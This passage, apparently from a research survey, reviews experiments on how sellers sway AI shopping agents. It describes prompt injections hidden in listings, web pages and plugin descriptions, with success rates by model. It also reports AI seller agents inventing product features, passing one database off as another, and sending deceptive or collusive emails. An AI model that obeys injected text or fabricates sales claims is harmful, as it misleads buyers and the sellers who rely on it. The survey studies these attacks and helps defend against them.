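Bagga and colleagues see this as a shared strategy that works across products and re-rankers. But GPT-4.1 proposed every revision in all fifteen searches, so the common style could partly reflect how that model tends to write sales copy. Repeating the searches with a different model would show how much.

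The rewrites stayed mostly faithful to the original listings. Three volunteers compared 100 rewrites, all from one of the final prompts, with the originals and gave them an average faithfulness score of 91 out of 100, with no score below 77. The volunteers did not check the text against the products, so a rewrite that repeated an exaggerated warranty claim from the original would still count as faithful.

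Some sellers have moved towards a similar style on their own. David Khandrius, an e-commerce consultant who writes titles for a client's baby stroller, told The Information that an older title might have been "travel stroller for beach park super compact airplane overhead". The newer one is "foldable compact travel stroller", and the description now mentions the beach, the park and the overhead locker in conversational phrases.

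Mehta, the Amazon executive responsible for Rufus, told Modern Retail (2025) that brands should keep their product facts current and don't need to do anything else differently. That advice fits the results with GPT-5 as re-ranker, where most rewrites gained nothing, but not the results with Llama. Sellers don't know whether Rufus is more like GPT-5 or Llama.

### Retrieval, purchases and rivals

Both experiments leave out retrieval, and wording that helps with re-ranking may hurt a product's chance of reaching the short list. Khandrius's old stroller title was clumsy because it tried to match as many searches as possible. If a retrieval system relies heavily on titles, the cleaner title could put the stroller on fewer short lists, and a gain of half a place on the remaining lists would not make up for many missed appearances.

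Rank gain is also an imprecise guide to sales. An agent that buys only its first choice still won't buy a toaster that moves from eighth to sixth place. An average gain of 0.57 places could come from many small moves near the bottom of the list or a few jumps to the top, which would have very different effects on revenue. ACES avoids this problem by recording the agent's choice, but its mock shop has no real payments or returns. Allouah and colleagues also note that their agents could not scroll, read individual reviews or draw on a customer's past purchases.

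Only one seller in each test changed its text. The places its listing gained in the ranking came from the other nine listings, and the market share gained in ACES came from the other seven products. Bagga and colleagues leave open whether widespread rewriting would lead to an arms race or settle down, and whether it would make listings more or less informative.

### Better matches or moved sales

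A rewrite helps a buyer when it gives the agent relevant information that the old listing left out. For example, a buyer whose toast keeps landing on the floor benefits if the agent learns about the Marlow toaster's high-lift lever only from the new listing. If the old listing had already described the lever in duller words, the new one gives the agent no additional reason to choose the Marlow.

According to Columbia Business School, the edits in ACES usually reworded or reordered a product's features. The mousepad that gained 21.8 points had not changed, and neither had its price or reviews. The sales figures alone can't establish whether the rewrite corrected the agent's mistake of overlooking an important feature or used a pleasing phrase that led it to pass over a better mousepad.

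In the Amazon data, most of these moves make little difference to buyers. Most of the ten candidates suit the request, so a rewritten product usually overtakes another reasonable option. Suitable products can still differ in ways that matter to the buyer, such as whether a toaster lasts two years or ten. Neither study checked whether the products that moved up were better than those they displaced. Researchers could test this by having judges with full specifications score the agent's first choice before and after each rewrite.

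The closest evidence on buyers' satisfaction comes from people shopping for themselves. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran field experiments on a retail platform that introduced generative AI tools. Sales rose, and returns and ratings did not worsen. Columbia Business School, where two of the researchers work, says prices did not change and attributes the increase to better search, clearer product information and faster answers. Smaller and newer sellers gained more than others. Of the other researchers, two consulted for the platform during the project and one works for it.

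If clearer text had mainly misled shoppers, more of them should have returned their purchases. The result is encouraging for truthful rewriting, but the tools did much more than rewrite descriptions, and these shoppers chose products themselves instead of using an agent.

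## Experiments on false claims and hidden instructions

The best truthful rewrites of Amazon listings moved products up by just under 0.6 places on average. Dishonest text can move a product up several times as far or send it to the bottom of the list, depending mainly on the model. In tests by Bagga and colleagues, one kind of disguised command raised listings by 3.4 places out of ten with Llama 4 Maverick and lowered them by 3.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

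### Attacks on the models of 2024

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, searched by computer for text that would make a model recommend a particular product first. They added this text to one entry in a catalogue of fictional coffee machines. It helped both a machine that the model seldom recommended and one that usually came second. The search altered the text piece by piece and kept whatever made the desired answer more likely. This method requires access to the model's weights, which sellers can download for open models but not for ChatGPT.

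Pfrommer and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, used a language model to write commands and refine the ones that worked. The commands promoted low-ranked products when added to the text of real product websites. They also worked on Perplexity, an AI search engine already in public use.

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, focused on such live products. They published 50 web pages for fictitious cameras, books and other items, and hid commands in some of the pages, for example in tiny white text. Then they asked Bing Copilot, Microsoft's AI search assistant, to recommend a camera from a selection that included both their fictitious cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm.

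Without an attack, Bing recommended the fictitious camera 34.0% of the time and the real one 57.9% of the time. A hidden command raised the fictitious camera's rate to 59.4% without changing the real camera's rate. Both rates could be high because Bing often recommended more than one camera. In a second test, Bing always recommended both of two comparable fictitious cameras until a command was added to promote one of them. Bing was then 2.5 times as likely to recommend the promoted camera as the other one. The promoted camera's rate had started at 100% and couldn't rise, so its whole advantage came from Bing recommending the other camera less often.

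In the camera tests, the new pages ranked too low to appear in an ordinary search, so Nestaas and colleagues named their own website in the request, which a real shopper would be unlikely to do. They avoided this problem in a test with two established pages, their research group's main site and its GitHub page, which were already among the top five results for the group's web address. In a footnote on the GitHub page, they told AI systems that the page was the only reliable source about the group. GPT-4o and Perplexity repeated the claim. Bing and Perplexity often did not cite the main site, although it was the top result in a traditional search.

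Hidden text also affected how models chose plugins, the outside tools that a model can call. A plugin's description goes straight to the model, much as a product feed does, and few users read it. Adding manipulative text to one news plugin's description made GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus up to 7.2 times as likely to choose that plugin over the other news plugins. In some cases its selection rate rose from zero to more than 90%.

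These results gave sellers a reason to attack regardless of what their rivals did. Nestaas and colleagues varied how many of four competing pages contained an attack. Each page did better with an attack than without one, but all four lost recommendations when they all contained attacks. Hu's game between two sellers has the same structure.

Nestaas and colleagues used simple, previously published techniques and did not try to find the strongest attack. They told the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft added protections to Bing. Their success rates therefore reflect how vulnerable the first AI search products were and are a poor guide to what a seller could achieve on the same products now.

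### Fourteen kinds of manipulation against five newer models

E-GEO tested attacks on five models from 2025. GPT-4.1 rewrote 200 listings under each of fourteen dishonest or manipulative prompts, and each model then ranked every rewritten listing against nine unchanged competitors. Under the ranking instructions, the models had to name any products with misleading or manipulative descriptions and place them at or near the bottom. The flag rate is the share of rewritten listings that a model named.

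The table gives the average rank gain for eight of the fourteen kinds of text, with the flag rate in brackets.

| Kind of text | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command disguised as the operator's instructions | −3.75 (99.5%) | −3.93 (100%) | −3.72 (100%) | +2.46 (76.8%) | +3.40 (21.0%) |
| Open demand for first place | −3.89 (100%) | −3.92 (100%) | −3.27 (100%) | −0.29 (93.9%) | +0.39 (76.5%) |
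| Invented statistics | −3.27 (97.5%) | −1.61 (100%) | −2.22 (97.4%) | +1.70 (62.9%) | +1.75 (59.5%) |
| Invented reviews and ratings | −3.76 (99.0%) | −2.98 (100%) | −2.74 (100%) | +0.47 (87.2%) | +1.60 (76.0%) |
| Fake awards and certificates | −3.68 (99.5%) | −2.12 (100%) | −1.85 (95.0%) | +0.74 (72.4%) | +0.88 (67.5%) |
| Extreme superlatives and guarantees | −4.14 (100%) | −4.17 (100%) | −3.86 (100%) | −2.77 (100%) | −2.26 (100%) |
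| Hints that rivals are inferior | +0.29 (25.3%) | −1.54 (89.0%) | −0.51 (74.6%) | +0.12 (52.5%) | +1.47 (33.5%) |
| Imitation of the style that models prefer | +0.41 (9.7%) | +0.49 (17.5%) | +0.73 (3.1%) | +0.95 (10.7%) | +1.01 (15.0%) |

GPT-5, Claude and Gemini detected nearly every command and every invented fact, and ranked those products lower. DeepSeek and Llama often ranked products higher for the same text. Invented statistics raised a product's ranking about twice as much as the best truthful rewrite with DeepSeek, and about one and a half times as much with Llama, even though stronger models wrote the truthful versions. Disguised commands raised it about three times as much as the best truthful rewrite with both models.

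The table omits six kinds of text. Five of them (keyword stuffing, formatting tricks, emotional pressure, heavy jargon and success stories) lowered a product's ranking with all five models. The sixth, suggesting that other products disappoint, helped only with DeepSeek and Llama.

Models have clearly improved since Bing recommended a nonexistent camera, but these tests can't show how much of the improvement comes from better training, because Bagga and colleagues gave all five models a short warning about manipulative descriptions, which may account for much of the resistance. Even with the warning, two of the five remained susceptible to commands.

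### What a flag measures

Across all 70 combinations of attack and model, listings with lower flag rates tended to gain more places, largely because the instructions told each model to rank flagged listings last. A randomly chosen listing starts at an average position of 5.5, so moving it to tenth place lowers it by an average of 4.5 places. GPT-5 flagged every listing full of superlatives, and those listings fell 4.14 places, close to the maximum. The correlation shows that the models mostly followed their instructions, but not that manipulative text would fail with a model that had no such instruction.

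The models didn't always apply the penalty either. In DeepSeek's rankings, listings with disguised commands rose by an average of 2.46 places, even though it flagged 76.8% of them. If only the unflagged 23.2% had risen, the average gain would have been at most 2.1 places, even with every one of them jumping from last place to first. DeepSeek must therefore have moved up some listings that it flagged as questionable. A shopping agent that relies on the model to apply the penalty itself could be inconsistent in the same way.

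Claude flagged every listing that contained superlatives or invented statistics, but superlatives lowered a listing's rank by 4.17 places and invented statistics by only 1.61. The invented statistics seem to have still appealed to Claude somewhat, even after it had marked them as suspect.

None of the models had documents or test results to check a listing against, so apart from any knowledge of the product from training, they could judge only whether the description sounded suspicious. They flagged heavy jargon in 92% to 100% of cases, though jargon can be accurate. They also flagged 33% to 56% of rewrites made with a prompt for an authoritative tone, which Bagga and colleagues included as a control that was not meant to be manipulative. This system can therefore lower the ranking of honest sellers who write confidently, and it may fail to detect dishonest sellers who write calmly.

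### When attackers learn to sound honest

Bagga and colleagues next ran an automated search for prompts that would raise a product's rank without attracting flags. The search started from four prompts: the authoritative control, superlatives, emotional pressure and imitation of models' preferred style. Over six rounds, a language model read the results from 300 training cases and proposed revisions. The feedback came from GPT-4.1, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama, but not from GPT-5 or Claude.

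The superlatives prompt improved greatly. With GPT-5, it went from losing 4.14 places to gaining 0.52, and its flag rate fell from 100% to 7.1%. With the other four models, the final prompt's effect ranged from −0.06 to +0.44 places, and no flag rate exceeded 4%. The emotional prompt improved even more, and its final version gained 0.41 to 0.83 places.

The revised prompts asked for a neutral, trustworthy tone instead of pressure or boasting, and warned against exaggeration. Bagga and colleagues conclude that, with this warning in place, products gain rank through better content rather than manipulation. The results support this for tone, since the optimizer was free to cheat but dropped hype because it lowered products' rank. The change also worked on two models that had given the optimizer no feedback.

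The evidence that the revised text was true is much weaker. The search rewarded a high rank and a low flag rate, and a false warranty claim in neutral language could achieve both. The volunteers who checked rewrites for faithfulness saw only text from the earlier, truthful experiments.

The size of the gains adds to the doubt. With GPT-4.1 as the writer, the final emotional prompt raised products by an average of 0.63 places across the five models. With the same writer, the best prompt from the truthful experiments raised products by an average of 0.29. The two averages come from different samples, and the smaller one is fairly noisy. The search may have found a better honest style, or it may have allowed GPT-4.1 to add attractive details that the original listings did not support. Comparing each rewrite with the manufacturer's specifications would settle the question.

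The search was also not very good at finding attacks. The prompt that imitates models' preferred style started with an average gain of 0.72 places and few flags, which was better than anything the search produced from the other three prompts. Six rounds of revision reduced that gain to almost nothing. Since the search made a successful attack worse, it may well have missed other effective ones, so its drift towards careful prose is limited evidence that careful prose is the most effective way to cheat. Bagga and colleagues describe the warning as a minimal defence and their attacks as incomplete. Stronger defences would use a separate filter or check claims against outside records.

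### Agents that choose where the money goes

Magentic Marketplace, a simulation that Microsoft released in November 2025, goes beyond rankings to purchases. AI agents acting for customers deal with agents acting for businesses such as restaurants, and then pay one of them. Microsoft's researchers let the businesses try fake credentials, invented popularity, alarming claims about competitors and injected commands.

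Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most but was affected by the more forceful commands. GPT-4o and two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4b, sent every payment to the manipulative business when it injected commands. A seller who did this to these three models would have taken the entire market, a far larger gain than the few percentage points that truthful rewriting produced in ACES, the mock shop with eight products.

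The customers and businesses in the simulation were artificial. In a public database of AI incidents, the OECD's entry *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* (2025) classifies the coverage as background information because the experiments harmed nobody.

Newer tests still find large differences between models. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) sent nine AI models on a total of 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. The models bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, and Claude Opus was the only one that never did.

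If each model made the same number of trips, Claude Opus turned down the deal on all 684 of its trips, so its true failure rate in that setting is probably below half a percent. The other eight models would have bought the deal on about 42% of their trips. That average could come from eight equally susceptible models, or from three that always bought the deal, one that sometimes did and four that hardly ever did. In the second case, a seller's profit would depend almost entirely on which models shoppers use.

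The 37% is the agents' failure rate. To calculate its gain, a seller would also need to know how often the agents would have bought the same product at an honest price. Manic used an obviously fake deal, so an agent could have rejected it using the information in front of it, which would not be possible with a subtler lie.

CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store*, published for Black Friday 2026, reports that AI assistants have accidentally steered shoppers to fake online shops that scammers built with AI. A scammer who never intends to deliver anything can promise any warranty at no cost, and won't care if the shop loses its reputation.

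### False facts in an ordinary tone

Suppose the listing for the Marlow T2 toaster claims a ten-year warranty, but the real warranty lasts two years. An honest manufacturer offering ten years could use the same words, so a model that reads only the listing must either believe both sellers or penalize both. Comparing the claim with the other nine listings might expose the lie, but it would also make the honest manufacturer's claim look suspicious.

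*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) simulates a marketplace run by AI sellers. Each selling agent sees only some of its product's real features and can add others to the listing. An added feature counts as fabricated only if it is missing from the product's full list of true features, so the same words can be accurate or fabricated depending on whether the seller guessed correctly. The simulation assumes that buyers, who can't see the full list, prefer listings with more desirable features, which makes lying profitable in the short run. This assumption matches how agents in the experiments respond to concrete attributes.

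Agents can also repeat a seller's claim more confidently than the evidence allows. *Shopping Companion* (2026), which tests agents on long shopping tasks, describes a customer with a toddler and a cat who wanted a lizard repellent. The agent recommended an ultrasonic plug-in and called it "100% safe for humans and pets". It had opened the product's record, which listed only lights, portability and eco-friendliness as features. The claims about ultrasound and pet safety came from the product's title, which the agent had seen in the search results.

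The title may have been accurate, and the study presents the case as a failure to verify, not fraud. But a dishonest seller could exploit the same failure by putting a false safety claim in the title. The agent would then present the claim to the customer as its own advice, with no sign that it came from the seller. Requiring title claims to match the structured data would catch a careless seller, but sellers usually fill in both, so a dishonest one could make them match.

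Sabbah and Acar (2026) tested eight common promotional devices on four AI models in *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article. Only product ratings consistently influenced the models as they influence people. Crossed-out prices and warnings about limited stock had mixed or negative effects. A seller would therefore gain little from faking a countdown or a discount, and more from faking a better rating.

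For all three models in ACES, an extra 0.1 stars increased how often agents chose a product by more than the average truthful rewrite did. The experimenters set those ratings, so the agents were acting on numbers that did not come from customers, as they would with an inflated average in a product feed.

This seems to conflict with the E-GEO tests, where the three stricter models flagged almost every listing with invented reviews, awards or statistics. But those prompts asked GPT-4.1 to fill the description with fabricated evidence, and none asked for one modest lie. An inflated average in the rating field also looks like any other rating, while a glowing testimonial in the seller's own description is more suspicious. The missing experiment would change one fact, such as the warranty length, and compare how agents treat the listing when the claim is true and when it is false.

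### Which sellers still gain from crude attacks

In E-GEO, a disguised command lowered a product's rank by an average of 1.1 places across the five models, and invented statistics lowered it by 0.7. A seller who doesn't know which model a shopper uses should therefore expect either tactic to lower the product's rank. But if the agent buys only its first choice, a product in eighth place would lose almost no sales by falling to tenth.

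Suppose agents make 1,000 toaster purchases a month. Weak models handle 200 of them and rank any listing with a disguised command first, while strong models handle the other 800 and rank it last. If the maker of a popular toaster with 30% of purchases used the command, its sales would fall from 300 to 200. A poor toaster that sells almost nothing would rise to 200. These numbers are invented and ignore any marketplace penalty, but they show how better models can deter the popular brand even though the maker of the poor toaster would still gain sales by using the command.

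Those 200 purchases fall towards zero as shopping agents stop using weak models. A plainly worded false warranty doesn't depend on weak models, since a strong model may accept it just as readily. The seller's greater risk is that a buyer's toaster fails in the third year and the buyer discovers the warranty is false.

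## Experiments with many competing sellers

In most experiments so far, one seller changed its listing text while its rivals left theirs unchanged. Experiments with several active sellers can measure how much a seller still gains when rivals respond. They can also show whether competition makes listings less honest and whether buyers end up with worse products.

### Gains when rivals rewrite too

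*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested rewriting methods, such as simplifying the language and adding quotations, on products, web pages and news. For products, GPT-4o-mini read ten listings and recommended the best five in order. Only three of the 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a statistically significant gain. The most effective method put a short summary at the top of the listing and raised Amazon products by an average of 0.36 places. About 26% of the products moved up, 13% moved down and the rest did not move. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method produced a significant gain, and all of them lowered the Amazon products on average.

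A listing's position in the model's input affected its ranking far more than rewriting did. Putting a randomly chosen Amazon listing first raised it by 2.77 places with GPT-4o-mini, nearly eight times the gain from the best rewrite.

Puerto and colleagues then let more of the ten sellers use the two best methods. The average gain per seller fell steadily and approached zero when all ten used the same method. This is partly because a list has a fixed number of places, so one product can rise only if another falls. Sellers may still want to rewrite their listings as more of their competitors do so.

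Suppose a rewritten listing gains ground only on listings that have not been rewritten. A seller that gains 0.36 places when none of its nine rivals has rewritten would end up 0.20 places above its starting position if five had not yet done so, and back at its starting position if all nine had. The last of the ten sellers to rewrite would already have dropped 0.36 places, which it would recover by rewriting. On this assumption, rewriting improves a seller's position by 0.36 places however many rivals have already done it, even though the sellers as a group gain nothing.

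*Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this with web pages. The study used questions collected by Aggarwal and colleagues, each with five pages, and rewrote zero to four of a page's rivals. An unedited page among unedited rivals received 20.0% of the answer. When all four rivals had been optimized, which the study counts as 80% adoption, pages rewritten with a single method received less than 20.0%.

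Leaving a page unedited was usually even worse. Averaged over all levels of adoption, an unedited page received 18.0% of the answer and a page with clearer formatting received 22.0%. This 4.0-point advantage was larger than the 3.0-point advantage from formatting when no rival had changed anything. For added quotations, which some of the simulated rivals also used, the advantage shrank slightly, from 1.9 points to 1.6.

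Sourirajan and colleagues also trained a small model to read all five pages and choose a combination from fifteen rewriting methods. Pages rewritten this way received 32.6% of the answer when no rival had optimized, and that share fell by only about a ninth as adoption rose to 80%. They were also the least faithful to the original among the methods checked, scoring 4.90, compared with 8.29 for unedited pages and 7.99 for pages that were only shortened. The rewriting prompts prohibited invented quotations, sources and numbers. The faithfulness score does not separate true additions from false ones, so a low score does not prove that the rewrites were dishonest. Still, a seller using such a tool to keep up with rivals would need to check what it had added.

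### A market with real goods

Neither study could measure the quality of the recommended products. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) could, because the products in its market were software tools that the researchers could run. They took ten popular tools for extracting Amazon data and ten for Instagram data from the Apify store, an online marketplace for such tools. They chose 30 Amazon products and 30 Instagram accounts, and asked for 12 facts about each, such as price or follower count, which made 360 questions per platform. Before the market opened, they ran each tool on all 30 products or accounts for its platform, so they knew which questions it could answer.

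On Amazon, the best tool answered 92% of the questions and four tools answered none. Of those four, one was a database of sellers' contact details and two collected reviews. A buyer choosing a tool at random would have succeeded 28% of the time on Amazon and 35% on Instagram.

An AI agent wrote each tool's description. It received the vendor's original description, the tool's input format, a real sample of the tool's output, all the rival tools' descriptions, and the number of times buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round. The agent was instructed to get its tool selected more often in the next round, but was neither encouraged to exaggerate nor asked to be honest.

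The buyers were also AI agents: Claude Code running on Claude Opus 5, and Codex running on GPT-5.6 Sol. For each question, a buyer saw the ten descriptions in a new random order, with code names in place of the tools' real names, and chose one tool. It saw no prices, reviews or usage figures. The researchers ran 20 rounds, using the vendors' own descriptions in the first. All ten sellers in a market used the same AI model. There were 20 markets, one for each combination of five seller models, two buyers and two platforms.

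In every market, the descriptions ended up claiming more types of data than the originals did. Tang and colleagues call this "toolflation", by analogy with monetary inflation. Under all five seller models, some of the added claims were for data that the tool failed to return for most products or accounts. On Amazon, the average number of such claims per description rose from 0.4 to between 0.9 and 1.6 under four of the models, and to 5.6 under Gemini 3.8 Flash.

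The table shows results over the last five rounds. The best tool's share is an average over the two buyers, while the ranges for buyer success show the two buyers separately.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Best tool's share, Amazon | Best tool's share, Instagram | Buyer success, Amazon | Buyer success, Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendors (first round) | 63% | 80% | 87–89% | 74–80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% | 91–92% | 78–92% |
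| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% | 83–93% | 89–92% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% | 89–94% | 90–93% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% | 87–90% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% | 29–31% | 40% |

The best tool lost at least ten percentage points of share in seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform. This hurt its vendor but often did not hurt buyers. Under the first four models, nearly all the choices the best tool lost went to other tools that could answer the question, and buyers were more successful at the end than at the start in 11 of the 16 markets. Listings that named the data a tool returns helped buyers match tools to questions. Bagga and colleagues had left open whether widespread rewriting would make listings more or less informative. In these markets it mostly made them more informative, despite some false claims.

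Some of the averages hide large differences between buyers. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the Amazon descriptions, the best tool ended with about 90% of Claude Code's choices but only 8% of Codex's, for an average of 49%. The same text could therefore win a seller nearly every sale from one shopping agent and very few from another.

#### When descriptions no longer tell products apart

Under Gemini 3.8 Flash, buyer success fell from about 89% to 30% on Amazon and from 77% to 40% on Instagram. Most of the study's researchers work at Google or Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, so they had no obvious reason to make this model look bad.

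The Gemini sellers listed data that was not in the output sample they had been given and copied the most popular descriptions. A standard measure of word overlap between two descriptions rose from 0.1 to between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 means identical vocabulary. In one round, the descriptions of six Amazon tools opened with the same sentence as the product-data tool description they were modeled on.

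Buyers then had almost no information except the order of the list. They chose the first tool listed for 61% to 79% of the questions, compared with 8% to 25% in the other markets. The researchers shuffled the order for every question, so choosing by position was the same as choosing at random, and success on Amazon therefore fell almost to the random rate of 28%. Tools that could answer almost nothing received between a quarter and two-fifths of the choices, although no buyer had picked any of them when they had the vendors' own descriptions.

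In a real shop, the platform decides the order of the listings. If listings stop distinguishing products, the platform gains most of the influence over what agents buy because it controls the first position. Affonso's simulation suggests how a platform that sells rank might use that influence.

The seller-contact database shows how the market rewarded false claims. With Claude Code as the buyer, the Gemini seller at first described the database accurately and got no selections. In the fourth round, it presented the database as a tool for product data and got ten selections, a number that later peaked at 53 in a round. The seller twice went back to describing a seller database, and each time the selections stopped until it copied the product tools again. With the other four models, the same database ended the run with an accurate description and no selections.

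This seller could not succeed honestly in the experiment, because none of the 360 questions asked for the contact details that its database contains. In the real Apify store, some customers want those details, and a misleading description might drive them away. The experiment may therefore overstate how much a specialized product gains by posing as a popular one. A toaster maker is less likely to lose customers this way, because they all want a toaster.

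### Instructions to be honest

Telling the Gemini sellers to be honest raised buyer success in this market. Tang and colleagues reran the Amazon market for ten rounds with Claude Code as the buyer, adding a sentence that told sellers to describe only what their tools return. Buyer success over the last five rounds averaged 94%, compared with 41% under the original instruction. When they instead told sellers that their revenue depended entirely on being chosen, success fell to 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol sellers behaved about equally well under all three instructions.

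An honesty instruction had much less effect in the simulated marketplace of *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, where sellers ran on four older models and knew only some of their product's real features. The researchers told every seller to be honest, but under competitive pressure the sellers invented 63% to 80% of the features they added.

The study then tried six ways of asking for honesty, including a polite request, a strict order, an ethical appeal and a checklist. Among sellers under pressure to win at all costs, the rate of invented features ranged from 43% to 93%, depending on the wording and the model, compared with 82% to 99% without any honesty instruction. The most effective wording warned sellers that false claims would damage their reputation. It lowered the rate to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the rate was still 72% for Llama 3.3 and 81%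 for Gemma 3.

Three differences could explain why honesty instructions worked so much better for Tang and colleagues. Their models were newer. Their sellers could also check claims against a sample of the tool's real output, whereas a seller with an incomplete list of features has to guess the rest or leave them out. Finally, Tang and colleagues tested the honesty sentence only with the neutral objective, not with the warning about revenue. Testing the newest models with incomplete product data, an honesty instruction and strong pressure to sell would help separate these explanations.

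Sellers in the simulated marketplace made up almost no claims when their product was distinctive, but made up far more when many sellers offered similar goods. Hotel reviews showed a similar effect of nearby competition. If this holds for real listings, those for toasters are more likely to contain made-up claims than those for specialized machinery.

The simulated buyers usually chose a listing with invented features over an honest listing for the same product. Gemma 3 did so 80% of the time when the listing contained a single false feature, and the other three models almost always did. The buyers could not check the claims, and a product with an extra feature is usually the better choice if the feature exists. The result shows that false claims helped sellers win sales in this market, but it doesn't show that the buyers reasoned badly.

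### Models trained to win sales

Sellers can also train a model on what sells. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches for electronics from Amazon, with an instruction to stay true to the product description. Twenty simulated customers chose between the two pitches, and the researchers trained the model on the pitches they preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the customers thought of each pitch.

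The paper's summary reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The first method increased how often customers chose the trained model's pitch by 6.3 points and misrepresentation by 5.7%. The second increased customer choice by 5.9 points and misrepresentation by 14.0%.

Misrepresentation under the second method rose only slightly, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches among the 1,024 products tested. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times and found the same rate before and after training in two of those checks, so the whole increase came from the third.

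Other results from the same study also show increases, but the results vary widely. With a different set of simulated customers, Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. Qwen's rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43% under the first method even though its pitches hardly sold better, so at least some of the false claims did not bring in sales. Together, these figures are weak evidence that training on sales makes a model dishonest.

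There is better evidence that training improved the pitches. El and Zou showed people pairs of descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the trained version, and people preferred the trained version's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). That gain makes this kind of training attractive to a seller whether or not the false claims contribute to it.

One of the misleading pitches made an ordinary claim that a shopper or an AI agent would have no reason to doubt. The original model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. The trained model's pitch said the case was made of soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

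### What these markets leave out

Tang and colleagues hid prices, reviews and vendor names so that any change in buyers' choices had to come from the descriptions. A real agent can use all three, so a toaster with 310 genuine reviews would probably keep some of its advantage even if every listing used the same words. The fall to 30% shows what can happen when buyers have only the sellers' text, which most closely resembles shopping for new products without reviews.

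Buyers in the tool market also never learned from their mistakes. Each question started a new session, which ended as soon as the buyer picked a tool. A real agent that got no answer would probably try another tool, and one with a memory might avoid the first tool in future. Bad experiences would correct false claims about durable goods much more slowly, because a false warranty can go unnoticed for years, whereas a data tool's failure is immediate and visible.

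Having all ten sellers use the same model probably made the collapse worse, because they all copied in the same way. In a real market, one Gemini seller might compete with nine sellers using other models, a mix the study did not test. Descriptions might then stay distinct enough for buyers to tell the products apart, but the one seller that exaggerates could also take a larger share than it did among nine imitators. Sellers also knew exactly how often buyers had chosen each rival, so they could easily identify the descriptions worth copying. Marketplaces usually reveal less, though bestseller lists are a rough substitute.

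The other experiments depend on simulated goods or simulated sales. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* used products from real brands' catalogues, but it treated any feature missing from the catalogue as false, and catalogues can be incomplete. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o sellers chose both the real and the advertised quality of each product. They misstated quality when they could be punished only through buyers' ratings. But the researchers set the prices and production costs, and therefore how much a seller earned by advertising a low-quality product as a high-quality one. Such a study can show that a model responds to a reward for lying, but not how large that reward is in an actual shop.

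### How a seller can deceive without deciding to

In the economic models described earlier, a seller weighs the gain from a false claim against the risk of punishment. A seller who hands the listing to an AI may never make that choice. Suppose the owner of Marlow asks an agent to update the toaster's description every week and sell as many toasters as possible. The agent sees that the bestselling rival's listing mentions a five-year warranty, and it adds the same claim to the Marlow listing. The owner did not ask for this false claim and may not read the new text.

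The Gemini sellers in the tool market did essentially this. Nobody asked them to lie, and each had a sample of its tool's real output. J.C. Penney could blame a human contractor for its links, but an AI agent can rewrite thousands of listings without any person deciding to cheat.

False claims can also end up in listings through selection alone. A seller might ask a model for ten versions of a description, try each for a week and keep the one that sells best. If each version has a 2.28% chance of containing a false claim, as with the untrained Llama, the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 21%. If the false claim wins extra sales, the seller will tend to keep that version.

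*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 leading models that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year, with no instructions about honesty. Of the 2,583 emails the agents sent one another, 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion, and false claims were the most common. The models that earned the most on their own were neither more nor less likely to send such emails, so buying a more capable model doesn't necessarily prevent them. Agents running low on stock had 58% higher odds of sending one. These were messages between businesses, not product listings, but they suggest that an agent's honesty can change with the state of its business.

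Delegation therefore changes which sellers are likely to mislead buyers. Fake reviews came mostly from sellers with little reputation to lose, but an established brand that delegates its listings can publish false claims unintentionally and lose its account if the marketplace finds them. This risk gives the brand a strong reason to add a sentence about honesty to the agent's instructions, supply complete product data and check the listing against the actual warranty. A seller with a disposable account can leave the instruction at "sell more" and keep any extra sales from the agent's false claims.

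## Tests on live assistants and evidence of manipulation on the web

Most of the experiments so far gave a model a fixed set of product texts. Commercial assistants open web pages themselves, and developers often change these assistants, so a gain measured in the laboratory might not last outside it. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* with a public benchmark called LIVE-GEO.

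One experiment used 80 invented brands in unusual product categories and put six versions of each brand's product on a live website. The six had identical specifications and nearly identical prices. One version kept its original template-generated text, and each of the other five was rewritten using a different method. ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini 3.6 Thinking and Grok then opened the pages and ranked the versions.

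The table shows the percentage of brands for which each version came first. Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the same descriptions and reviews as text instead of opening the pages.

| Version | ChatGPT | Grok | Gemini | Claude (text only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 44.9 |
| CORE | 76.3 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 2.6 |
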